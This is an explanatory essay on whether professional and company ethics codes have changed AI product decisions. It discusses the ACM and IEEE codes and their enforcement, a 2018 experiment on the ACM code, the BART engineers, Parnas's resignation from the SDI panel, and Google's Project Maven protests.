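# Have Engineers' Ethics Codes Changed Which AI Products Get Built?

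## What the codes require and how to tell whether they changed a product

Engineers who build AI products work under two kinds of written ethical rules. A professional code states the duties that a professional society sets for its members. The societies that matter most for AI are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, which began in electrical engineering and now also covers much of computing. A company code is a set of rules a company writes for itself, such as AI principles, a responsible AI standard or a usage policy for customers.

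Company codes and collective pressure from employees have changed some AI products, but it is hard to find a decision traceable to a professional code. Professional codes may still have an effect, since an engineer who decides against proposing a bad feature leaves no record. But where the reasons for dropping a product or contract are public, they tend to be the company's own rules, staff pressure, customers, law or money.

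### What an engineer who sees danger should do

ACM adopted its present code in June 2018, replacing one from 1992. The code requires computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" (ACM, 2018). If their leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". But misguided reports can also do harm, so the code says engineers should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

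The duty to report dates from the 1992 version, but the passage on machine learning is new. Engineers should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, engineers need to reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Read literally, this is a strong rule that would cover most products from developers of large language models, who keep finding abilities and failures they did not foresee. But engineers decide for themselves how often to reassess a system.

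The ACM code is unusually plain about refusal, meaning an engineer's decision not to do assigned work on ethical grounds. It makes the engineer's own ethical judgment "the final guide" on whether to take a job on. The sentence sits in a clause about technical competence, where someone looking for a right to refuse might well miss it. Taking internal documents outside the company is harder to justify. A member may disclose confidential material if it is evidence of a breach of the law, of the organisation's rules or of the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". These presumably include regulators but not newspapers, so it is doubtful that the code permits most leaks.

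The current IEEE code (IEEE, 2020) is much shorter. Members agree "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The code does not specify who should receive the disclosure and has no clause on turning down work for ethical reasons. AI appears once, as "intelligent systems", in a promise to improve public understanding of new technologies.

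ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also approved a joint Software Engineering Code at the end of 1998 and published it in 1999. It is the most demanding of the three, mainly because it gives managers duties. The full text appeared in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, in the magazine Communications of the ACM. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe", and should disclose "any actual or potential danger" to appropriate people or authorities. They should normally raise a serious violation with the people involved first, and go to the authorities when that is "impossible, counter-productive, or dangerous". Managers should not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code, and should "not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project". The two societies intended the code for anyone who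 claims to be a software engineer, member or not.

All three codes depend heavily on the reader's own judgment. The ACM code, for example, lets engineers build a system that does harm on purpose if the harm is "ethically justified". An engineer who believes that a targeting system will save soldiers' lives can therefore build it, and a colleague who disagrees can refuse, without either of them violating the code. ACM concedes that its code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and a code for a whole profession could hardly be much more specific. But its effects are difficult to trace, because a code that permits both choices can't explain why an engineer made one of them.

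### Who enforces the professional codes

Membership of either society is voluntary, and most software work needs no licence. ACM has roughly 100,000 members and IEEE more than 400,000, many of them students, academics or engineers in other fields, while the world has tens of millions of software developers. The heaviest sanction either society can impose is expulsion, and an expelled member can keep working on the same product. By contrast, a doctor struck off the medical register for misconduct cannot lawfully practise.

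Under ACM's 2022 enforcement procedure, sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to bans from conferences and publications to expulsion. If an accused member took the case to a hearing before ACM's full governing council, three-quarters of the council had to vote for any sanction. The society's chief executive and the chair of its ethics committee could also decline any complaint, including one in which another organisation had "a more substantial interest". A dispute between an AI company and its own engineer over a product looks like a clear example of such a complaint.

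An ACM committee reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that ACM received only five to ten complaints a year under its code, of which two to five fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. ACM keeps most of the outcomes confidential.

Misconduct in academic papers gets far more attention. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 376 complaints about publications for fiscal years 2017 to 2025, with 115 upheld so far. In one case, conference organisers had added citations of their own work to other people's papers, and ACM barred the main offender from its venues for 25 years. ACM can punish people this severely because it controls journals and conferences they want access to, but it has no say over what Google or OpenAI releases.

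In IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023), the board announced a five-year suspension for a senior member who had broken the code's clause on harassment. No sanction that either society has made public appears to concern an AI product. The confidential files could contain one, but a secret sanction would do little to deter anyone else.

IEEE's written policy is to stay out of product disputes. It refuses reports about "any other organization, including the employers of members" in the FAQ for its reporting line, and advises members to find their own counsel or consult the employer instead. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* also excludes "potential, hypothetical, or future issues" and complaints against whole departments. An IEEE member who finds a danger in an unreleased AI model has a duty to disclose it promptly, but IEEE will not take the report.

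IEEE has in the past backed engineers against their employers. In 1975 it filed a court brief in the case of three engineers whom BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, had dismissed after they raised safety concerns. Its lawyers argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, so firing an engineer for doing so breaches the contract. In 1979 IEEE's board supported Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after she reported a fault in a New York police dispatch system. ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* recounts her case. IEEE started an ethics hotline in 1996.

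The support did not last. A group of IEEE volunteers wrote in *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017) that IEEE's leadership closed the hotline and ended ethics advice and support in 1997 and 1998, and in 2005 formally barred its conduct committee from supporting members in disputes with employers. The volunteers were campaigning to reverse this, and some had lost committee seats in the process, so this is one side's account, though IEEE's present reporting rules are consistent with it. They found no published reason for the change. Legal risk is one plausible guess. When ACM considered merely disclosing more about members who broke its rules, its law firm warned of a "significant" risk of defamation claims.

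ACM's ethics committee has noticed that its reach is limited. Marty Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, which covers July 2023 to June 2024, lists one project on applying the code to non-members and another on its role in AI ethics, each with a budget of $5,000. The committee also finished revising the enforcement policy in March 2024. Four of its 21 members came from industry.

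Defenders can fairly reply that policing was never the codes' main purpose. In *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Bernd Stahl and Susan Winter credit professional codes with raising awareness, stimulating debate and developing good practice. If that works, engineers who have the code in mind should decide differently from engineers who don't, but a 2018 experiment on the ACM code found no such difference. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (2024), the computer scientist Moshe Vardi says he thinks the ACM code offers a clear guideline, to support the public good, but that Big Tech workers by and large "do not seem to be asking themselves hard questions". This is his impression and not a survey result, but it points to a problem that tougher enforcement wouldn't fix, because most complaints would have to come from the same workers.

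### Company codes

Unlike a professional code, a company code can directly affect decisions about products. Executives approve the code, usually after lawyers and policy staff have drafted it. Employees whom the executives appoint then interpret it, often through an ethics review, which is an internal check of a proposed product, feature or contract against the code. A reviewer with enough authority can stop a launch, which no ACM committee can do.

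The same arrangement weakens company codes because the reviewers work for people who may badly want the launch and who can overrule them or rewrite the code. Staff seldom get a vote on changes. A company that breaks a published promise may face bad press or a regulator who considers the promise deceptive, but it can avoid most of that trouble by changing the promise first.

Company codes also make it harder to tell who deserves credit. Google published its AI principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. If a reviewer later rejects a product under rules like these, the company code is the immediate cause, but the people whose protest led to the rules may deserve part of the credit.

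### Four routes from conscience to product

An engineer's ethical concern can affect a product in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence. The least visible is following a code, when an engineer or reviewer applies a written professional or company rule and the design changes or the launch stops. This may happen often, but outsiders rarely learn of it because the evidence is in internal review files.

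Refusal is more visible inside the company, whether or not the engineer also resigns. Its effect depends on how hard the engineer is to replace. If a manager can reassign the work the same afternoon, the refusal keeps the engineer's conscience clear but doesn't change the product. If the engineer is a rare specialist, refusing can significantly delay the work.

Engineers who petition or resign together put more pressure on a company than one engineer acting alone. A company can replace one objector, but it may struggle to replace a whole team, and a public letter with thousands of names also affects its recruitment and reputation. None of the three professional codes mentions petitions or organised refusal. They encourage engineers to support ethical colleagues, but almost all the duties they set out are for individuals.

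The remaining way for an engineer to change a product is to prompt other people to act, by whistleblowing or leaking. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Leaking means giving internal documents or information to the press or public without permission. One act can be both, as when an employee gives a newspaper proof of a hidden danger. If the product then changes, it is usually because a regulator, legislator, customer or embarrassed executive responded, so it is harder to establish how much the engineer contributed.

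### Five questions for every case

When a company cancels a product after a protest, the protest may have had little to do with the decision. Five questions help to separate influence from coincidence.

1. Was there a product decision? This means a decision to build, release, sell, restrict, delay or withdraw a product or feature, or to accept or decline a contract for it. A new ethics board or training course doesn't count unless a product changed as a result.

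2. Did the objection come first? Companies sometimes publish principles that justify a choice they have already made, so dates matter.

3. Do records or decision-makers credit the objection? Internal emails and sworn testimony are the best evidence. Public statements are weaker, because executives may prefer to cite ethics when the product was selling badly, or may play down a staff protest to avoid encouraging the next one.

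4. What else pushed the same way? A new law, a lawsuit, poor sales or a technical failure might have ended the product anyway.

5. Did the change last, or was there displacement? A company can return to the work once attention fades. Displacement is what happens when one company declines work and another company does it.

The third question is usually the hardest to answer, and few cases will pass all five. A case with the right order of events but no record of the reasons is still evidence, though weaker, especially if the company was also losing money on the product. In cases of displacement, where a rival takes the contract, objectors who only wanted their own employer out of the work succeeded, but those who wanted nobody to build the product failed, except perhaps for any delay or extra cost they imposed on the customer.

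Publicity also skews the sample. Reporters cover public protests at famous companies, but an objection that an engineer raises privately with a manager never becomes a case, whether the manager drops the product or ignores the objection. There is no good way to tell which of these outcomes is more common.

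## What happened when ACM and IEEE codes were put to the test

If professional codes change products, they should do it by changing what engineers choose or by helping engineers who object. Researchers have tested the effect on choices in an experiment with the ACM code. The evidence on objectors is older and comes mainly from the cases of three engineers whom the BART rail system dismissed in 1972 and a computer scientist who quit a missile-defence panel in 1985.

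### An experiment with the ACM code

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined starting as a lead developer at a fictional company. Roughly half (29 students and 49 professionals) learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, saw a short version of it and got a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

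The dilemmas were fairly realistic. The researchers first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions at work, but found that participants might not remember any or be willing to discuss them face to face. So they collected 82 posts about ethics from a question-and-answer site for programmers. Seven of the final vignettes came from these posts and four from an earlier study of company codes. The researchers mostly favoured dilemmas that had divided a small pilot group, since a code can't do much where everyone already agrees.

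The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students had spent time on the page with the code, and excluding the two who hadn't did not change the result.

One vignette resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company, took code home before leaving for Uber. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among students, 27 of the 29 with the ethics code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 without it. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 with the ethics code and 47 of the 56 without it chose to stay, or 84% of each group. This vignette could hardly have shown that the ethics code works, because most participants chose the safer option without it.

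Answers to another vignette left far more room for improvement. Participants had to decide whether to write software that evades a test. The case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an inspection.

| Participants | Would write it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
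| Students without the code | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals with the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals without the code | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Of the professionals, 40% would have written the cheating software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had just seen the ACM code. This is arguably more worrying than the headline result. (The published table labels the answers A and B, but only this reading fits the paper's other findings.)

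Knowing about the scandal may have mattered more than seeing the code. After the vignettes, participants could say whether they recognised any news stories, and 19 students mentioned Volkswagen. None of the 19 would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their own decisions resemble notorious cases, which is a nice idea with little evidence behind it. Anandayuvaraj (2022), reviewing the experiment, notes that the sample was very small. The experiment also didn't control which students knew the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. A student who recognises the scandal also knows which answer looks bad. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, so the finding can't be applied to working developers.

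The main result rules out a large effect from briefly reading the ACM code, but not much else. A rough calculation suggests that, on a question that splits people 40 to 60, the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the code had changed one developer's mind in ten, they would probably have found no effect. On the vignette about collecting user data, participants with the code leaned towards the same answer in both samples, by 16 points among students and 13 among professionals. That could be a real effect, or a pattern that chance tends to produce somewhere among 11 questions. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, said that the team was "unable to find any effect", which is more careful than the headline of the NC State press release that quoted him, *Code of Ethics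 Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018).

The comparison group also read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM text adds to a general appeal to behave well. A company that doesn't already emphasize ethics might gain more from the code. The choices were hypothetical, and a developer answering a questionnaire has no deadline and no manager waiting for the feature, so both groups probably overstated their willingness to refuse. The participants were general software developers in 2018. AI engineers at a company that talks about catastrophic risk every week might respond differently, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

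### Having a code and enforcing one

There is much more research on company codes, and it is almost as inconclusive. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% reported that codes work, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant one and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive. Each study counts equally in these percentages, whether it surveyed a few dozen students or several thousand employees.

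Differences in method explain some of the disagreement between studies. Questionnaires tend to give flattering results, especially when researchers ask managers about their own company's code. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with theirs, which is poor evidence that it changed anyone's conduct. Studies of students are more negative. Kaptein and Schwartz think this may be because many of them test people immediately after they read a code, which oversimplifies how codes influence attitudes. The same objection applies to the ACM experiment, including the half done with professionals. If a code works by shaping training and office habits over several years, an experiment in which people read it for a few minutes won't detect the effect.

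Only a handful of studies used harder data. One, which Kaptein co-wrote, followed Amsterdam's Schiphol airport for six months after it introduced a code, and damage to company vehicles fell by 25%. That is a real outcome, but it comes from one organisation, and many things can reduce vehicle damage. Kaptein had also helped more than 40 companies develop codes, so he had some stake in their success.

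A 1982 experiment put participants in a position closer to that of an engineer with a doubtful product. Their imaginary boss had mistakenly reported that a project would earn a big profit, when the correct figures showed it only breaking even. The boss asked them to sign the wrong version and destroy the correct figures. Some participants learned that the company code did not cover such a case, while the others learned that it promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. The decisions of the two groups differed by only 3%. The experimenters concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. That is fair, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes a code will help an engineer resist a manager.

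Codes seem to work better when organisations enforce or support them. An exercise with students in 1987 suggested that codes have an effect only if they carry sanctions. In a 1994 survey, having only a code was associated with worse perceptions of ethics at work, while having a code, training and an ethics office was associated with better ones. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed. The figure rose to 32% when the analysis also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers had made it part of the organisation.

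Meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, give similar results. According to *Good apples in good barrels*, they suggest that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, although few studies have tested it. The most favourable result comes from a University of Maryland dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, which found significant benefits from codes themselves as well as from enforcement and top managers' support. Another meta-analysis partly supports critics of vignettes. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) unexpectedly found that several factors were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they would do. Studies of intentions may therefore understate some influences, though this need not apply to codes.

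Almost all of this research concerns rules that an employer writes and could enforce. No local manager backs an ACM or IEEE code, and neither society normally disciplines anyone over a product. The null result in the ACM experiment is roughly what would be expected from the studies of company codes.

### The BART engineers

BART's planners wanted computer-controlled trains that could reach 80 miles per hour and run 90 seconds apart. Westinghouse won the contract for the automatic train control system in 1967. *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994) reports that Westinghouse was the lowest bidder and that nobody had tested or demonstrated its design.

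Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, began sending his superiors memos criticizing the system in April 1969. According to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Hjortsvang predicted that once the system was in full operation, it would fail every three and a half hours on average, and each failure would stop a train. Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst, sent similar memos and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, thought BART and its contractors were supervising equipment installation and testing unprofessionally. His managers did not respond to his concerns either.

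Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who passed a report to the other directors and then went to the press. In February 1972 the board voted by a large majority to back the managers, who began trying to identify Helix's sources. On 3 March the managers told the three engineers to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons.

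Before the board met, Bruder had telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and sent a report to the state senate in June. The legislature's investigation started from that report and criticised BART's management in November. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a train had received a corrupted speed command, sped up when it should have slowed down, and crashed at Fremont station, injuring a few passengers.

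Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* says the crash "decisively confirmed" the engineers' concerns. That is a little generous, because the engineers had mostly complained about oversight and testing, and an official hazard analysis had already identified the danger of excessive speed commands in 1971. Hickman notes that the lead contractor had not followed up on that analysis before the accident. The engineers were right on the broader point. Hjortsvang had complained that no systems engineering group was making sure the parts worked together, and more than twenty years later Hickman singled out the same gap.

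The most important early safeguard for BART's trains seems to have come from a source other than the three engineers. BART had divided its track into about 1,500 electrically separate blocks. Currents in each block were supposed to detect a train and signal the trains behind it to slow down. If a block failed to detect a train, the blocks behind it went back to signalling a clear track, and the next train could run into the undetected one. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 91846* (1980) explains that tests in July and August 1972 had shown that detection was not always reliable, particularly for cars without power.

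The commission, which had legal authority over BART's safety, therefore allowed the system to open only with a manual backup. A supervisor at each station held a train until a colleague further down the line confirmed that the train ahead had moved on, which kept trains two stations apart. The commission imposed this condition on 31 August 1972, a month before the Fremont crash. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 83339* (1974) attributes the condition to what the commission's own staff had learned from the tests. The publicity around the dismissals may have made the staff more alert, but the engineers can't claim much credit for the condition.

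There is a stronger case that they influenced what came next. After the engineering society's report and the crash, the state senate commissioned three distinguished engineers to review the train controls, and their January 1973 report broadly supported the dismissed men. That report led to a backup for BART's train protection system. IEEE Spectrum reported in 1975 that BART was installing the backup at a cost of $1.3 million, though Westinghouse still considered it unnecessary.

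A senate committee also hired Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to study how a new computerised backup might fail. The backup replaced the station supervisors during 1974 and stored each train's last known position even when the track stopped detecting it. The laboratory recommended additions such as a circuit that stops a train if it runs through a station, and BART adopted them all. In 1980 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a newer backup that would let trains run about twice as close together, though still far more than 90 seconds apart.

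It is plausible that the engineers helped bring about these changes, and the link is partly documented, since the society acted on Bruder's call and the legislature acknowledged the society's report. But a crash three weeks after opening would probably have led to an inquiry anyway, and the regulator already knew about the detection problem. The best guess is that the three engineers brought more and earlier scrutiny, which improved the backup systems. They did not persuade BART to delay its opening or fix the controls first, though their memos might have achieved this if anyone had acted on them.

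People invoked professional ethics mostly after the engineers were dismissed, and not always in their defence. Unger defended their conduct by citing the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which puts the public welfare first. But in November 1972, officers of the California society accused the local chapter that had investigated BART of behaving unethically, citing a clause against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But the society soon dropped the BART case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's contractors.

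IEEE filed its court brief in January 1975, nearly three years after the dismissals. Unger explains that it set out general principles and did not side directly with the engineers, who were suing BART for $885,000. Shortly afterwards BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and they accepted. They were short of money, and their case was weakened because they had falsely denied to their managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. The timing suggests that the brief helped a little. But the settlement meant that no court ruled on IEEE's argument in their case, and the brief could not change the trains. The three engineers took between one and two years to re-establish their careers.

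### Parnas and the missile-defence panel

In May 1985 the US Defense Department's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization asked David Parnas, a leading software engineering researcher, to join an advisory panel. The panel was to advise on the software for President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Parnas resigned on 28 June, having concluded that nobody could ever build trustworthy software for the job.

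The eight essays he sent with his resignation appeared that December in ACM's magazine. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) starts by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a bridge or an analogue circuit, small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the outputs, so engineers can calculate how the system will behave between the points they test. Software has too many possible states for any team to test them all, and a tiny change can produce a completely different result. Programmers come to trust large programs by testing them under realistic conditions and fixing whatever fails in use.

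Missile defence software could not be tested realistically before the first nuclear war, and there would be no time to correct mistakes during it. The software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Attackers might also destroy some of its computers and sensors. Parnas added that program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct, could not solve the problem, and that he did not expect AI research to help.

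Parnas, who was not a pacifist, had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and he wrote that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgments. But he presented his decision as an ethical one and titled his later account of it *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). He had given up work that paid $1,000 a day, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* he said he would stake his professional reputation on the programme's failure.

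Parnas, a university professor who advised the military part-time, was far safer than the BART engineers. He told Peace Magazine that he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once, but "surprisingly" did not (Parnas, 1987, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*). He also described scientists who privately agreed that the system Reagan had promised wasn't real, but told him the money was good for their laboratories. Presumably many of them had more to lose than he did.

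Parnas's resignation attracted a great deal of press coverage, but the panel carried on without him. Charles Seitz, a member who had stayed, argued in a public debate that the software was feasible, and Bowyer (2002) later built course material on software ethics around that debate. As Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the United States never built the system. But the programme also faced enormous costs and doubts about the weapons themselves, and then the Cold War ended. Parnas may have made it harder for officials to dismiss the software problem, but there is no good evidence that he changed what they funded.

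### Three arguments about what a code can do

The philosopher Michael Davis gave perhaps the best-known defence of professional codes in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). He describes a code as an agreement among engineers about how they will all work. An engineer who alone refuses to cut a corner can cite only a personal scruple, and the employer can look for someone less fussy. If every engineer follows the same code, the employer gains nothing by looking elsewhere. Each engineer gives up the chance to win work by cutting corners and in return is protected from competitors who would otherwise do so.

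Davis's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its last launch in January 1986, Robert Lund, who ran engineering at the company that made its booster rockets, recommended against launching in the cold. Lund's boss told him to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund gave in, and the next day the shuttle broke apart and seven people died. Davis argues that Lund should have kept thinking like an engineer because other people were relying on him to do so.

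Davis's argument requires that the engineers who could replace someone who refuses a task know the code and expect each other to follow it. In McNamara and colleagues' sample, only 39 of the 105 professionals had heard of ACM and knew that it had a code. An AI engineer who refuses a task because of the ACM code can't credibly tell a manager that the next candidate will refuse too. Even a candidate who knew the code could often accept the task without breaking it. Software development isn't a tightly organised profession, though Davis may well be right about what a code could do in one.

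John Ladd, also a philosopher, thought the whole project was confused. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that ethics is open-ended reasoning, so a professional body can't settle what is right by adopting a document, and that a code with penalties is more like a law. In a later paper, which Kaptein and Schwartz quote, he added the practical objection that the people who need a code most "will not adhere to it anyway", while good people already know what they ought to do.

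Davis reasonably answers the philosophical point by arguing that agreements can create new duties. Driving on the left in France is wrong only because everyone there has agreed to drive on the right, and engineers could similarly agree on how much testing is enough. Ladd's practical objection seems too simple. Two-fifths of the professionals in the ACM experiment were willing to write test-evading software, and it's hard to believe that none of them could have been persuaded not to. Some probably saw it as an ordinary client request. Ladd also assumes that codes make no difference to good people, but *Good apples in good barrels* reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. Still, the developers who saw the ACM code were no less willing to cheat than the rest, as Ladd would have predicted.

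Brent Mittelstadt, who works on the ethics of technology, turned to AI specifically in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). By then companies and governments had published dozens of sets of AI principles, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt gave four reasons to expect them to work less well than they do in medicine:

1. AI developers have no common aim comparable to the patient's health, and no formal duty to put users' interests ahead of their employer's.

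2. They come from many disciplines and lack a long professional history that spells out what good conduct means in practice.

3. They have no proven methods for turning principles into design decisions.

4. They face little legal or professional accountability if they break the principles.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because structural engineers also work for companies whose interests differ from the public's, yet many countries hold them to strict duties through licences and building law. The second and third reasons describe a young field and may matter less as AI developers gain experience, although commercial pressure could keep good methods from spreading.

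The lack of accountability is the most serious of the four, and the BART case supports that view. Hjortsvang's memos got no significant response in nearly three years. The state regulator got a manual backup within weeks of the tests because BART could not carry passengers without the regulator's permission. But legal power was not enough either. Hickman points out that the regulator had little experience with transit and provided very little oversight while BART was developing the system. For several years, nothing connected the engineers who had the knowledge to the regulator that had the authority.

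### Has a professional code changed an AI product?

No company or engineer is clearly known to have publicly credited the ACM or IEEE code with a decision to change, delay or drop an AI product. ACM's policy committee called for a suspension of facial recognition in 2020, but the best-known vendors had already pulled back.

The lack of public credit for the codes is fairly weak evidence that they have no influence. An engineer who wants to stop a feature will usually do better by pointing to a law, an angry customer or one of the company's own published rules, even if the worry came from reading the ACM code. But engineers who resign or go public have strong reason to cite any authority that supports them. If they thought the ACM or IEEE code would persuade their employer or the public, some of them would presumably have quoted it by now.

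## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, after thousands of its employees objected. This is the best-known case of engineers changing a product decision at an AI company. The protesters appealed to Google's own motto, "don't be evil", and professional codes played no visible part. Other companies took on the work, and the US military now uses Maven widely.

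### What Google was building

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would find and label vehicles and other objects in the footage, in up to 38 categories, for analysts to check. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* made Google's part public in March 2018. A Google spokesperson told them the company was providing TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building machine learning systems, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

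Google contributed more than TensorFlow, which the Pentagon could have downloaded for free. The Pentagon needed people who could make the software work on drone video. According to an internal timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google Cloud team visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve it, including its user interface, and were considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, met 50 members of the Google team on one visit.

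Google had won the 18-month contract in September 2017. It held the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, under an agreement that barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Google's share was $15 million, according to the leaked emails, and its sales team expected Maven's budget to grow to $250 million a year. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal was "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, predicted that the news would get out anyway and asked whether Google should announce the deal on its own terms, but it never did.

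### Three months of protest

Most employees outside the cloud division first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. After the press reports in March, Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and that the contract was worth only $9 million.

Employees responded with a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints in full. They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They answered Greene's assurances by arguing that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help with the tasks she had ruled out. They also argued that Maven would damage Google's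 brand and its ability to compete for talent, and that Microsoft and Amazon's involvement did not excuse Google's.

More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The count reached nearly 4,000 by mid-May and later passed 4,000, about 5% of Google's full-time staff.

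Google made its first concession in April, when Greene told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, as Meyer (2018) recounts in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury*. Greene was sorry that Google had signed the contract without such principles.

About a dozen employees had decided to resign by the middle of May. Some told Gizmodo that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work. Others were mainly upset that executives had become more secretive and less willing to listen. One had realised they could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google".

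Academics joined in with the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons. It had almost 300 signatures on 15 May, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018), and 1,179 by 25 June. The academics warned that commanders who came to trust object recognition would be tempted to reduce human review, until drones could kill without it. Two signatories listed a lifetime achievement award from ACM's group on human-computer interaction, but the letter, like the employees' protest, quoted Google's motto and didn't mention the ACM code.

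On 31 May The Intercept published the leaked emails, which contradicted Greene's $9 million figure. The next morning, according to The Intercept, Greene told cloud staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not renew it. A week later she admitted in an internal note that she "did not always have accurate information" about Maven.

Google announced its AI Principles on 7 June in a post titled *AI at Google*. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". These limits were much narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" that employees had wanted. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It isn't clear that the principles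 would have ruled out Maven, since software that labels objects in video has many uses besides helping to injure people.

### The air gap refusal and the JEDI bid

Earlier in 2018, a small group of engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues nicknamed the "Group of Nine", had protested by refusing to build an "air gap" that their managers wanted. This security feature physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's, and government agencies with sensitive data often insist on it. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), the engineers didn't think Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. After hearing them out, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature.

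An employee who signs a petition keeps doing the job, and executives can't know whether the employee will ever do more. The nine withheld work that Google needed immediately. Without an air gap or similar measures, Google would struggle to get the certifications required for many sensitive contracts, so a few people could hold up far more revenue than Maven was bringing in. Delay can also have the same effect as cancellation when the customer has set a deadline for bids.

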